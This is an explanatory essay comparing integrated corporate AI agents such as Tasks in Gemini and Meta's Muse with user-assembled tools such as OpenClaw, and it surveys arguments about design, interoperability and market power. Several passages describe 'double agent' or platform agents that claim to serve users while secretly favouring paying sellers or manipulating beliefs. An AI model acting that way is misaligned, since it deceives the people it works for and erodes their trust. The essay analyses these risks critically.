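# Corporate AI Assistants and Tools People Combine Themselves: The Design Argument and Its Critics

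## What the two designs are and how they differ

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and responds with text or actions. The chatbots most people know respond mainly with text. Since mid-2026, the large AI companies have also released personal agents, assistants that can read a person's mail, book a restaurant or buy groceries for them.

In an integrated assistant, one company controls the AI model, the information about the user, the connections to other services and the window the user types into. With user-composed tools, a person selects AI parts that are supplied separately, connects them and can replace them one at a time.

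The choice between the two designs has become a dispute about economic power. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warned that one company or a handful could dominate personal agents, and would then decide what people buy, whom they buy it from, and which news they see. Six months earlier, FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, had cited a free program called OpenClaw as evidence that a single firm need not supply every part of an agent. Both authors have worked with the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and both write as advocates. Their opponents reply that a single product is easier to use and secure, or that both designs depend on the same expensive technology.

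### The layers of an AI system

Chips and data centres form the bottom layer and do the computing. The base model runs on this hardware. It is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text, code or instructions for an action. Most people use a base model over the internet, and it runs on the computers of the company that made it. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on other hardware.

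A base model alone has no access to anyone's inbox. The next layer, the harness, is ordinary software around the model that provides such access. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out whatever action the model's output calls for, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the task is finished.

Context is everything the system holds about the user and the user's work: documents, preferences, and past conversations. It is a separate layer because a base model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. *How AI Agents Remember* (2026), a blog post about OpenClaw, explains that the impression of continuity comes from text files the software loads at the start of each conversation. The assistant's knowledge of the user therefore stays with whoever keeps those files.

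Connectors are software that lets the system read from or act on another service, such as a mailbox or a shop. The interface, at the top, is where the user types or speaks.

### One meeting, moved twice

Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday. The assistant has to read the email, look for a free hour in the calendar and reply.

Google's current product for this kind of errand is Tasks in Gemini, which launched in May 2026 as Gemini Spark. According to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, the user switches the Gemini app from "Chat" to "Tasks" and types the request. Tasks has built-in connections to Gmail and Google Calendar, which stay off until the user turns them on. Google's software then fetches the email and the week's appointments and passes them to a Gemini model. At launch the model was Gemini 3.5, inside a Google harness called Antigravity, according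 to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Tasks runs in Google's cloud, so it keeps working after the user shuts the laptop. Google designed the agent to ask before it sends an email or spends money, so the reply waits for the user's approval.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant whose code anyone may read and change, handles the same request from the user's own computer. Its makers intend it for jobs like checking inboxes and coordinating calendars. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously in the background. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one Gateway on each machine manages all the messaging connections, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. The user can send the request about the meeting as a WhatsApp message.

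The Gateway then gathers the context, including the assistant's memory. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes this memory as plain text files in a folder on the user's disk, with "no hidden state" behind them. USER.md holds preferences, such as a rule against meetings before ten. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. The user can open any of these files and edit or delete a line. The Gateway also manages the connections to the email and calendar services, and it sends the relevant material to the base model the user has chosen. The model returns a draft and an instruction to send it, and the software on the user's machine carries out that instruction.

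The user can change the model in the middle of a conversation with one command, `/model`, and memory and connections stay in place. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, if the model the user picked for that conversation is unreachable, the request fails visibly and the software does not silently switch to another supplier.

| Step | Design | Who holds the data | Who chose the part | Who could replace it |
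|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Tasks in Gemini | Google | Google | Google; the user can switch the connection off |
| | OpenClaw | The user's mail provider | The user | The user |
| Check the calendar | Tasks in Gemini | Google | Google | Google; the user can switch the connection off |
| | OpenClaw | The user's calendar provider; preferences sit on the user's disk | The user | The user |
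| Write the reply | Tasks in Gemini | Google | Google | Google |
| | OpenClaw | The company that runs the selected model, or only the user if the model is local | The user | The user |
| Send the reply | Tasks in Gemini | Google | Google; the user approves the message | Google |
| | OpenClaw | The user's mail provider | The user, who also sets the approval rules | The user |

OpenClaw is less private than a quick description suggests. FitzGerald writes that the user's data lives locally, which is true of the memory files. But a model has to receive an email's text to answer it, so a user who selects Claude or ChatGPT sends that text to Anthropic or OpenAI. If the mailbox is with Gmail, Google also has the original. Searching the notes sends data out by default too, because OpenClaw uses an OpenAI service to find notes by meaning and not only by exact words. A user who wants the search to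 stay on the machine has to choose a local alternative in the settings.

Running an open-weight model at home closes most of these gaps, and FitzGerald recommends small ones for sensitive tasks. But OpenClaw's documentation advises against older or weaker models for agents that have tools or handle untrusted input, and an agent that answers mail from outside meets both conditions. A user with modest hardware may therefore have to choose between keeping email at home and using a model strong enough to handle it safely.

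Users can connect Tasks to Google's own products and more than fifty outside apps, including OpenTable and Instacart, and can add their own written instructions. But Google describes no option for running Tasks on another company's model or harness, so someone who prefers Claude for drafting has to leave Tasks to use it.

### Shared formats: MCP, Agent Skills and AGENTS.md

Parts from different suppliers fit together only if they follow common formats. Three of these formats come up often in the dispute, and both designs use them.

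The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connectors. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, which lets one shape of plug work with many devices. The supplier of a calendar writes one small program, an MCP server, that lists what the calendar can do, and any assistant that supports MCP can then use the calendar. Ten assistants and fifty services would need up to 500 connectors if each pair required its own, but only about 60 pieces of software if everyone follows the standard. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024, and TechTarget's *How the Model Context Protocol simplifies AI development* reports that OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and that Microsoft added it to several services. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* now lists the Agentic AI Foundation, not Anthropic, as the standard's parent organisation.

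Agent Skills is a format for reusable instructions. A skill is a text file, usually named SKILL.md, that explains how to do one recurring job, and the harness loads it when a request calls for that job. A skill for moving meetings might tell the model always to offer two alternative times. OpenClaw uses these files, and Google lets users upload them to Gemini, so in principle a person could write a skill once and use it in both. A skill that depends on a tool only one of the products has is harder to reuse in the other.

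AGENTS.md is a text file of instructions that a harness loads at the start of every session. The convention comes from programming, where the file typically tells a coding agent how to build and test a project. OpenClaw loads an AGENTS.md file along with its memory files. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md. Both files are plain text, so a user can copy the contents from one to the other.

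Formats like these provide interoperability, the ability of products from different suppliers to exchange data and work together. They cover connectors and written instructions, but they do not make a model or a harness replaceable. No format requires a company to let outsiders connect to its products. For example, Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp, in a case FitzGerald recounts, and the Italian and European competition authorities intervened.

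### Modular inside, replaceable from outside, and owned by whom

Much of the argument over "modular" and "open" AI conflates three questions: whether a system is made of distinct modules, whether outsiders can replace those modules, and who owns each one. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Tasks in Gemini is modular inside. When Google announced the agent, it named the model and the harness as distinct components, and it linked outside apps through MCP, the same standard that independent developers use. This modularity lets Google's engineers put a newer model into an existing harness, but does not let users do so. The product is open to outside software only through its connectors, and Google decides which partners are listed.

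Meta's agent, Muse, is built similarly. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual computer in Meta's cloud for each user, which holds the agent and the user's data and credentials. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Payments go through Stripe's Link. Muse therefore has several modules, including one from another firm, but Meta chose them all. Users decide which apps to connect and whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it, but Meta hosts the machine. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta could technically reach the data inside, although company policy forbids it. Meta has announced a version, due later in 2026, with an encryption key that only the user would have.

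Conversely, users can sometimes replace parts they do not own. The chipmaker Nvidia offers NemoClaw, an open-source product on OpenClaw's framework that starts with Nvidia's own models but lets the user swap in others. Meta itself released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters, under a permissive licence in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for local assistants of the OpenClaw type. Many people who assemble their own tools also own few of the parts. For example, someone who runs OpenClaw with a rented model and a Gmail account can replace every part but owns little beyond the computer and a folder of text files.

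The two designs are therefore best understood as ends of a range. Tasks and Muse are near the integrated end. OpenClaw with a rented model is well towards the other end, and OpenClaw with an open-weight model on the user's own computer is further still, though even that user did not make the chips or train the model. A product can also be open at one layer and closed at the next. OpenAI's agent, Dots, runs on OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra. Yet it connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to 爱范儿's *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the new agents. Products near one end can also borrow ideas from the other. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw.

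By late 2026 consumers could choose among Muse, Dots, Tasks in Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok Bot and Manus's Cue. Prices ranged from free, for Tasks in six countries and basic use of Muse in the United States, to at least $100 a month for an individual subscription that included Dots. Anthropic's Claude Duet appeared in October only as a research preview with a waiting list, open to paying subscribers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026).

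### The positions in the dispute

Advocates of user-composed tools argue that an assistant's design helps determine who profits from it and who controls it. If people can replace each part, they say, no supplier can exploit them for long, whereas an integrated assistant concentrates data, user habits and bargaining power in a few firms. Defenders of integration answer that most people want a task done and do not want to assemble tools, and that a company that controls every layer can make the parts work together and take responsibility for their security. A third group doubts that design matters so much. These critics say that both kinds of system need capital and organisation for chips, base models and the upkeep of free software, and that whoever provides them may hold the power even if users can freely rearrange the parts on top.

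## The case for tools that people combine themselves

Supporters of user-composed tools usually make two arguments together. The design argument is that people work better and more freely with tools they can use for purposes the maker never planned. The argument about power is that an agent that sits between a person and every shop, newspaper and friend should serve that person, not a company with something to sell. Someone can accept one argument and reject the other, and the two lead to different demands on AI companies and governments.

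### Found stones and planned tools

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov gave the design argument its most ambitious form in *The AI We Deserve*, an essay that Boston Review (2024) published with replies from the musician Brian Eno, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and others. His example is an app he made for himself. While using an AI service to study languages, he noticed a feature that might work with two other services. He cannot write code, so he had ChatGPT write the app, which took less than an afternoon. The app produces short stories built around the words he keeps forgetting, with native-speaker audio, and can make sixty of them in six languages in about fifteen minutes.

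Morozov thinks it matters that he did not set out to solve a problem. He borrows this idea from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941 and whose essay on craftsmanship came out in 1953. Storm distinguished two ways of making things. In "design", the maker begins with a goal, such as a building, and chooses materials to reach it. In "eolithism", the maker begins with the material and finds a use for it. Eoliths are stones that early humans supposedly picked up and used almost as they found them. Storm imagined a man "strolling along in the stonefield, fed, contented, thinking preferably about nothing at all", who happens to see a stone that might do for a spearhead and only then thinks of making a spear. If the stone makes a poor spearhead, he can use it for something else. Archaeologists now doubt that people shaped eoliths at all, but Storm's distinction does not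 depend on whether they did.

A designer judges everything at hand by how well it serves a fixed goal, while Storm's wanderer discovers goals by handling things, so the same things offer more to a curious person. Storm thought mass production left people longing for odd, local solutions that only the wanderer's method could produce. He also complained that engineering schools made students unlearn that method.

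Morozov turns this into a criticism of AI research since the 1950s. The General Problem Solver of 1957, which Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote with support from the RAND Corporation, needed a clearly defined goal and fixed rules, the conditions of a well-run office. Morozov argues that this suited the field's corporate, military and government backers, whom he calls the "Efficiency Lobby", and that researchers came to treat goal-seeking as the whole of intelligence. They left out what he calls ecological reason, the exchange between people and their surroundings in which the purposes themselves change. He does not believe machines can have ecological reason, but he believes they can help people exercise it, and that today's language models are better suited to this than older software because they have no single built-in purpose. He compares ChatGPT to a workshop where someone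 who has found a stone tests what it is good for.

Morozov wrote before the large companies sold personal agents, but his distinction applies to them. Someone who asks Tasks in Gemini to move a meeting supplies the goal, and the agent finds the means. That is adequate for moving a meeting. But people who never handle the mailbox, the calendar and the model separately may lose something later, because they have fewer chances to notice what else those tools could do together.

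Morozov has reservations about user-composed tools, however. All three services he uses charge fees, and the one that turns text into audio costs $99 a month. He writes that it is "as if someone privatized the stonefield" and charged people to enter. He also worries that an app for one person is like a car where a train might do. Other learners could reuse his stories and save the energy of generating new ones, but a company that charges by the query has no reason to encourage this. He wants public and cooperative alternatives, and he thinks a political movement has to come before the technology. He offers the MIT Media Lab as one warning. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, cited Storm in 1970, but the lab took money from corporations and the Pentagon, and its playfulness became a selling point for gadgets.

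The essay makes a philosophical argument and gives one example. The example is good evidence that a person who cannot program can now combine services in an afternoon, but weaker evidence that many people do. Morozov only guesses that thousands of people have built something similar, and someone who has studied languages for more than twenty years has unusually strong reasons to try.

### Illich's test and the Unix rule

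In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, described the kind of tools that leave people free. He called a tool convivial if anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they chose themselves. Using it requires no certificate, and its existence does not oblige anyone to use it. One of Illich's examples was the telephone. Callers decide whom to ring and what to say, and the telephone company does not shape the conversation.

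Neither kind of assistant fully meets the conditions. Tasks in Gemini is easy to use, but users can only choose tasks that Google's connections allow. OpenClaw can serve almost any purpose, but many people could not install it without help. The large companies do worse on the condition about obligation. FitzGerald points out that Google has put Gemini into Android, Search and Workspace, and that Microsoft has bundled its agent into Office 365, which makes these agents "all but unavoidable".

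Programmers have a similar rule. Unix is an operating system that researchers at Bell Labs began writing in 1969. In 1978 Doug McIlroy and two colleagues there set out its guiding habits: make each program do one thing well, and expect its output to become the input of another program that nobody has written yet. Unix users can join programs with a "pipe", which passes text from one to the next. For example, one program finds every line in a diary file that contains "Friday", a second puts those lines in order, and a third counts them. The people who wrote the three programs did not have to plan for this job or even know one another.

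The rule works because the programs share a simple format, plain text. OpenClaw's memory files and the shared format for skills follow the same idea. But a language model, unlike a Unix program, may respond differently to the same input, so a chain of AI parts is harder to predict even when the parts fit together. Unix also began as a system by programmers for programmers, while the design argument has to hold for people who aren't programmers.

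### Software that users can reshape

In *Malleable software* (2025), Litt, Horowitz and colleagues tried to extend that freedom to people who do not program. They work at Ink & Switch, a research lab that builds experimental software, and use "malleable software" to mean an ecosystem in which anyone can adapt their tools to their needs "with minimal friction".

Litt and colleagues describe a team one of them worked on, which tracked its projects with index cards taped to a wall. People moved the tape, added checklists and set aside special areas for certain cards. When the team switched to a web-based tracker, the program could not represent these areas, so the team gave up that part of its process. New ideas that had taken minutes to try now took hours of configuration, if the software allowed them at all. Litt and colleagues accept that mass-produced software has brought polish, reliability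 and reasonable prices, but they argue that the further a person's needs are from the average user's, the more customisation is worth compared with polish.

Advocates of tools that people combine themselves argue that the usual ways to adapt software do not go far enough. Settings offer only the choices a developer foresaw. Plugins can change only the parts of a program that the developer has opened to them. Open-source code permits any change, but even a skilled programmer may need hours to set up a large project before changing the colour of a button.

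They propose three principles instead. The first is a "gentle slope" from using a tool to changing it, an idea they take from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and colleagues. Each small gain in power should require only a little learning. In a spreadsheet, for example, a person can begin by typing a number into somebody else's budget, later change a formula, and eventually build a new sheet, all without opening a separate programming environment. OpenClaw's editable preferences file and one-line model switch are small steps of this kind, but writing a new connector requires much more learning.

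Their second principle is to build tools rather than apps. Apps typically don't share data, so a person planning a trip has to copy details between a notes app, a map and a calendar. If several tools can work on the same data, the person can use each for what it does best. The third principle is communal creation. Litt and colleagues think it would be wasteful for everyone to make everything from scratch. A hospital department needs only one intake system and enough skilled people to maintain it for everyone else.

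A person can now describe a program and have AI write it. Litt and colleagues use AI in this way and think it is a good reason to pursue malleable software now, but they write that "AI code generation alone does not address all the barriers to malleability". They compare AI coding in today's software market to a talented sous chef in a food court, where customers can only order from a menu. A chatbot that produces a new web app does not let people alter the apps they already have. The new app may not share data with other tools, and its owner may have to go back to the chatbot for even the smallest change.

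The group's prototype, Patchwork, stores documents and the code of tools in the same shared system. While writing their essay in it, Litt and colleagues could not easily see how long each section was, so they made a section word counter in a few minutes with AI help. It worked on the existing document at once, and co-authors could load it from a link. Another tool they made, for tracking requests for feedback, was rarely used, but it had taken little effort to make.

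This is direct evidence that the approach can work for a small group of software researchers who built the system they were testing. The group lists serious problems it has not solved: who should decide how a shared tool develops, how developers would earn a living from small tools, and how people could safely accept strangers' modifications to software that handles private data. The last problem has already arisen with OpenClaw, where, according to FitzGerald, attackers have distributed add-ons that steal users' data.

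An article in Lawfare predicts that most people will be able to generate custom software quickly and cheaply within a few years. But useful software needs access to a person's data and to other systems, and better design cannot change the fact that the large platforms decide who gets it. Amazon, for instance, blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the fullest version of the power argument in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They begin by asking three questions about intermediaries in general: whether the intermediary represents one side, as a lawyer should, or goes back and forth between two, like a matchmaker; whose interests it advances; and how far it determines what the two sides can do with each other.

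They argue that today's large platforms stand between buyers and sellers, or writers and readers, take value from both, and set the terms on which they meet. eBay, for example, introduces buyers to sellers but stops them from exchanging contact details and dealing directly. Platform agents follow the same pattern. They are AI agents that a platform company, or a company that hopes to become one, controls and designs to serve its own interests. An agent advocate represents only the user. It could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see and control what it does.

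Kapoor and colleagues describe a continuum from separate agents for email, groceries or investments to a single "digital concierge" that handles most of what people now do online. They expect people to start with the separate agents and end up with the concierge. Colville, writing after the 2026 launches, describes the companies' ambition in nearly the same terms, as one assistant replacing dozens of apps and websites.

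Four harms follow from platform agents, they argue, and an advocate could reduce each of them.

The first is surveillance. Targeted advertising today relies on statistical guesses about millions of people and barely affects any one of them, as the low click rates on adverts suggest. An agent that reads a person's mail and remembers years of conversation would hold information closer to what a close friend knows, which its owner could use to manipulate that person. An advocate would keep the data under the user's control. It could also visit a shop or social network for the user and bring back what they wanted, without exposing them to tracking and adverts.

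The second harm is to markets. People can sometimes get around an intermediary today, for instance by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. Someone who leaves all shopping to an agent has fewer chances to do this or to compare offers, and the agent's owner could favour its own goods or those of paying partners. The owner could also make the agent work best with its other products, which would make leaving harder. If buyer and seller each had an advocate, the two could deal directly. They would still need a service to match them, but an advocate could watch that service for abuse and switch to another.

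The third area is attention. A platform agent that reads the internet for its user decides what the user sees and how to present it. Small signs of approval or disapproval, repeated over years, could change what the person believes and wants. An advocate would filter by the user's own priorities. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an advocate could also decide whether an article is worth a few cents, a decision that now takes a reader more effort than the article is worth.

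The fourth harm is private government. Platforms already write and enforce rules, often without a fair procedure. A company could use an agent to block an action before the user takes it. It could also enforce its commercial or political rules with the methods that developers use to stop models from giving dangerous help. An advocate would not be subject to the platform's rules in this way, although it would still have to obey the law.

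These harms were predictions in 2025, because the big companies had not yet launched their personal agents. Kapoor and colleagues reasoned from the past conduct of search, shopping and social network companies. FitzGerald recalls that Google was fined €2.4 billion for burying rival shopping services in its search results, and notes that a search page at least shows alternatives, whereas an agent often makes a single recommendation. He also reports that OpenAI has introduced adverts to ChatGPT. Such cases show that companies have the motive and, in search, have acted on it. There is less evidence for the claim about manipulation by a machine that knows its user like a friend, because no older product is closely comparable.

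### Why platform agents are the default

Kapoor and colleagues give four reasons to expect platform agents unless somebody intervenes. New technology tends to reflect the economy it comes from, and platforms dominate the digital economy. Platform companies already have the users, whose behaviour helps the companies improve their agents. They have spent billions on AI and want a return. Finally, agents threaten the current leaders, so challengers such as OpenAI and xAI try to become platforms themselves, while the leaders buy or undercut the challengers.

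The last reason means that fierce competition would not by itself produce loyal agents, because a company that defeats Google might simply take its place.

The launches since mid-2026 fit this forecast fairly well. Colville notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft have each released an agent that draws on its maker's strength in other markets. He counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products connected with the companies' assistants. Yet OpenClaw, which began with one Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, is evidence that an outsider can still set the industry's direction. According to FitzGerald, it prompted nearly every major Chinese technology company to launch an equivalent. OpenAI then hired Steinberger.

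### Models, standards and market rules

To change the default, Kapoor and colleagues ask for open standards, rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors, and public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns.

Models come first because an advocate built on a rented model is vulnerable. A small company could build a loyal agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might change its strategy. Open-weight models offer more security, though less than the name suggests. In 2025 many of the best came from Meta, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kapoor and colleagues expected the American licences to forbid agents that drew revenue away from the platforms, and they noted that Chinese models are subject to the Communist Party's rules. They therefore wanted democratic governments to pay for public models. They also wanted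 affordable public computing power, because they doubted that ordinary devices would soon be able to run a good enough agent.

The standards would deal with safety in a market that no single company polices. Each agent would carry credentials that describe its abilities and identify, probably through an anonymous code, a person or company accountable for it. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Some already exist. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* lists Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. Clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion, as payment networks do for online purchases.

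Kapoor and colleagues think a clearinghouse could not become the next platform, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. Payment networks are not a reassuring model, though, since the US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, accusing it of monopolising debit-card networks.

The market rules would stop platforms from blocking users' agents and might require them to offer authorised agents a direct connection. Users would also have a right to take their data to another provider. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose a related rule for companies that supply AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to companies whose applications compete with their own. The rule would forbid them to hold back those rivals through unfair prices, slower responses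 or worse service. This would matter to the small firms that might build advocates on rented models.

### The objections Kapoor and colleagues answer

Kapoor and colleagues consider several reasons for doubt. One is that agents might prove too unreliable or expensive for wide use. This was reasonable in early 2025, but the large companies now sell agents to the general public. Another is that shops and news sites might limit the power of platform agents by blocking them. Some do block agents, as Amazon does with ChatGPT, but such blocks also stop agents that work for the user, and a company that owns both a shop and an agent can let its own agent in.

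A more serious objection is that people may prefer platform agents. The platforms have more data, engineers and security staff, and hundreds of millions of people chose company chatbots when alternatives existed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some of the harms of platform agents would justify moving as far towards advocates as safety allows. This is a reason to want advocates to exist, but it gives a busy person little reason to choose one.

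Kapoor and colleagues also accept that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI agent always follows its user's interests, and it may be impossible. They concede that a company that starts with a loyal agent would face the same temptations as a platform and might give in, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Their best answer concerns network effects, the advantage a service has because everyone's friends already use it. An agent could create one group chat across several messaging services, so its users would not have to persuade their friends to move. This differs from earlier attempts, provided the services give the agent access. Their only answer to the temptation to become a platform is the rules they propose.

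The remaining objections are that agent advocates would not stop criminals from using agents for fraud, keep many agents from failing or colluding together, or prevent job losses. Kapoor and colleagues agree. They say that, with suitable safeguards, agent advocates would still be a "pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That claim is too strong, because they concede elsewhere that a decentralised economy of agents is riskier than one the platforms control, and someone defrauded by a badly supervised agent would be worse off.

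### The programmes of 2026

In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, published by the Open Markets Institute in June 2026, Sally Hubbard starts from the legal meaning of "agent", someone who acts for another. Estate agents and lawyers owe duties to their clients. Hubbard argues that AI agents doing the same work should owe the same duties, or that users should at least know when an agent is working for a company. Otherwise, a traveller who asks an agent for a flight cannot tell whether it found the best fare or took a commission. The agent may also have better information than the airline about how much the traveller would pay.

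Hubbard also recommends audits of agents, interoperability, strong protection against surveillance, and a ban on using control of AI infrastructure or distribution to shut out rivals. To limit surveillance, Hubbard would like ordinary users to have the data protections that AI companies already give their business customers.

The institute's second report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026), deals with concentration in the market for agents. Colville, who presented its findings, warns of a risk beyond biased advice. If people reach shops, banks and public services mainly through a few agents, whoever controls those agents could cut off access, or threaten to, for political ends. Colville thinks the danger is smaller where users can easily change agents, because a company that treats them badly will lose them. Ease of switching is therefore central to the argument, and FitzGerald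 insists that lock-in is "a design choice, not a technical reality".

In *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, the technologist and blogger Anil Dash (2026) sets out four tactics and rates the progress of each. His plan relies on developers and users. He expects little from American regulators, whom he considers mostly captured or complicit.

The first tactic is to get people to use AI through open interfaces that the large companies do not control. Dash rates progress on this as good because mature free tools exist in almost every category. The second is to make switching between models easy, ideally automatic, so that every supplier knows it can be replaced at any time. He thinks this is also going well because business customers demand it. The third is to use free models. Dash estimates that they trail the leading models by about six months, a pattern he calls "frontier minus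 six", and are good enough for most uses. He rates progress here as only "okay" because the results or the experience still involve too many compromises for most people. The fourth is to win over the many people who are angry about AI with tools that respect their objections. Dash admits that this is the idea most people think he is crazy for.

The tactics depend on one another. An open interface lets users switch models, and switching to one that costs only what it takes to run puts pressure on the large companies' revenue. Dash contrasts this with the familiar business strategy of giving away one product to sell more of another. A community with nothing to sell doesn't need to capture that revenue itself and can leave the savings with users.

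The weak point is the supply of free models. Dash writes of non-commercial models that keep pace with the leaders, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from companies that release them for their own reasons. Meta, which gave away Muse Glimmer, also sells Muse. If such companies stopped publishing new models, people could still run the old ones, but the six-month gap between them and the leaders would grow. Kapoor and colleagues ask for public funding for this reason, but Dash's programme has no equivalent.

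In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, Dash (2026) also hopes for many small AIs rather than a single free rival to ChatGPT. Communities would make these AIs for their own needs, and the makers would answer to the people who use them. This is close to the communal creation that Litt and colleagues describe, and it answers part of Morozov's complaint about apps for one person. Dash suspects that many such tools already exist without publicity, but gives no count.

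### Easy to reshape, or loyal to the user

A tool can be easy to reshape and still belong to one company. When Illich wrote about the telephone, AT&T ran most of the American telephone network. It also owned half of Bell Labs, where Unix began. Litt and colleagues praise HyperCard, a program from the 1980s that let Macintosh users build interactive stacks of cards and move gradually from reading to programming. HyperCard belonged to Apple, which stopped selling it in 2004, and its users could not prevent that. Airtable and Notion, which they also cite as successful customisable systems, are commercial services. Morozov's language app has the same weakness. He can rearrange it, but any of the three companies behind it could raise its price or withdraw its service.

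A loyal agent, on the other hand, can be a sealed product. People expect a lawyer to be competent, keep secrets and take no money from the other side. A company could offer an agent on the same terms, running in an encrypted cloud, with a legal duty to its users and no replaceable parts. This agent would satisfy much of what Hubbard asks for and the central demand of Kapoor and colleagues, but it would not help Storm's wanderer.

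*Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) distinguishes "agenticity", which is what an agent can do, including how well it works with other systems, from "agentiality", which is whom it serves. An agent with high agenticity and no agentiality may be a "double agent", which claims to represent the user while secretly working for others. Tools that people combine themselves can have the same problem. Someone may choose every part of an OpenClaw setup and still receive slanted shopping advice if the rented model favours certain sellers. Being able to replace the model helps only if the user notices the slant.

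In places the two arguments conflict. Kapoor and colleagues want agents to have credentials that describe their design, abilities and tools. But each time a person changes the model or adds a connector, the result is a different agent. If every change required a new certificate, tinkering would become slow and perhaps expensive. Illich wanted tools that anyone could use without a certificate. Certifying only agents that can spend money might reduce the conflict, but people want their own agents to be able to do this.

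The arguments also depend on people doing different things. Kapoor and colleagues assume that "few users will build their own agents". They expect small companies to build advocates with open models, and most people to choose among finished products. Their case would hold even if hardly anyone edited a memory file, as long as these companies could get models and access to other services, and users could leave a company that betrayed them. The benefits that Morozov, Illich, and Litt and colleagues describe come from changing a tool or finding a new use for it. Their arguments don't require everyone to program, but a person who only picks a better assistant from a list gets few of these benefits.

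## The case for one integrated assistant

The companies that sell integrated assistants expect most people to care more about handing off work than about rearranging their tools. Meta promotes Muse as an agent with "no learning curve" that works for people without technical experience. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes agents "built to handle everything". Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core products, told the Financial Times that the company wants to build one personal agent for the whole of a person's life, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Serious arguments support integration, but they are stronger for some layers of an AI system than for others.

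### Parts that have to be tuned together

In *The Role of Product Architecture in the Manufacturing Firm* (1995), Karl Ulrich distinguished two ways to divide a product into parts. In a modular architecture, each component has one function, and engineers can change it without redesigning the others. In an integral architecture, one component has several functions or several components share one, so changing one component forces changes to others. In Ulrich's example, a modular trailer has a box to protect the cargo, a fairing to cut wind resistance and a separate hitch, while an integral trailer has a shell whose sections serve several of these functions at once. Modular trailers are easier to vary and repair, but integral ones can be lighter because every part adds weight and a designer who controls all the parts can reduce weight in any of them.

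The speed, cost and reliability of an AI agent also depend on the whole system. For example, the time it takes to move Thursday's meeting to Friday depends on the model, how much of the mailbox the connector returns, how much memory the harness loads and how often the harness calls the model. If the connector returns a thread of forty messages, the model may have to process all forty again at each later step. A company that controls both the connector and the model can trim what the connector returns and train the model to work from the shorter version. An OpenClaw user can edit the connector but cannot retrain a rented model.

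Small errors also add up. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes about 60 per cent of ten-step tasks without a mistake. At 99 per cent per step, it completes about 90 per cent, so a little tuning where components connect can make an unreliable product usable.

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen, the business theorist known for his work on disruptive innovation, and Michael Raynor argued that integrated firms do best while a product is not yet good enough for its customers. Firms then compete on performance, and standard connections between parts limit performance because they stop engineers from adjusting both sides at once. Early mainframe makers, for instance, could hardly leave the operating system to outsiders when its design depended on every other part. Once the product is more than good enough, buyers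 care more about convenience, price and customisation, and specialists who supply separate parts catch up.

Christensen and Raynor also set out the conditions under which separate firms can supply the parts of a product. Buyer and supplier must know which properties of a part matter, be able to measure them, and understand how the part will affect the rest of the product. A calendar connector nearly meets these conditions. A developer can list what it must do, such as find, create and move events, and check that it does so. The interface between a base model and a harness is further from meeting them. MCP fixes the form of a request, but no standard specifies how well a model will choose among thirty tools or recover from a failed step, and a new version may respond differently to the same instructions. The theory therefore gives a reason for one company to supply both model and harness,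 but much less reason for that company to hold the user's memory files or own the mailbox.

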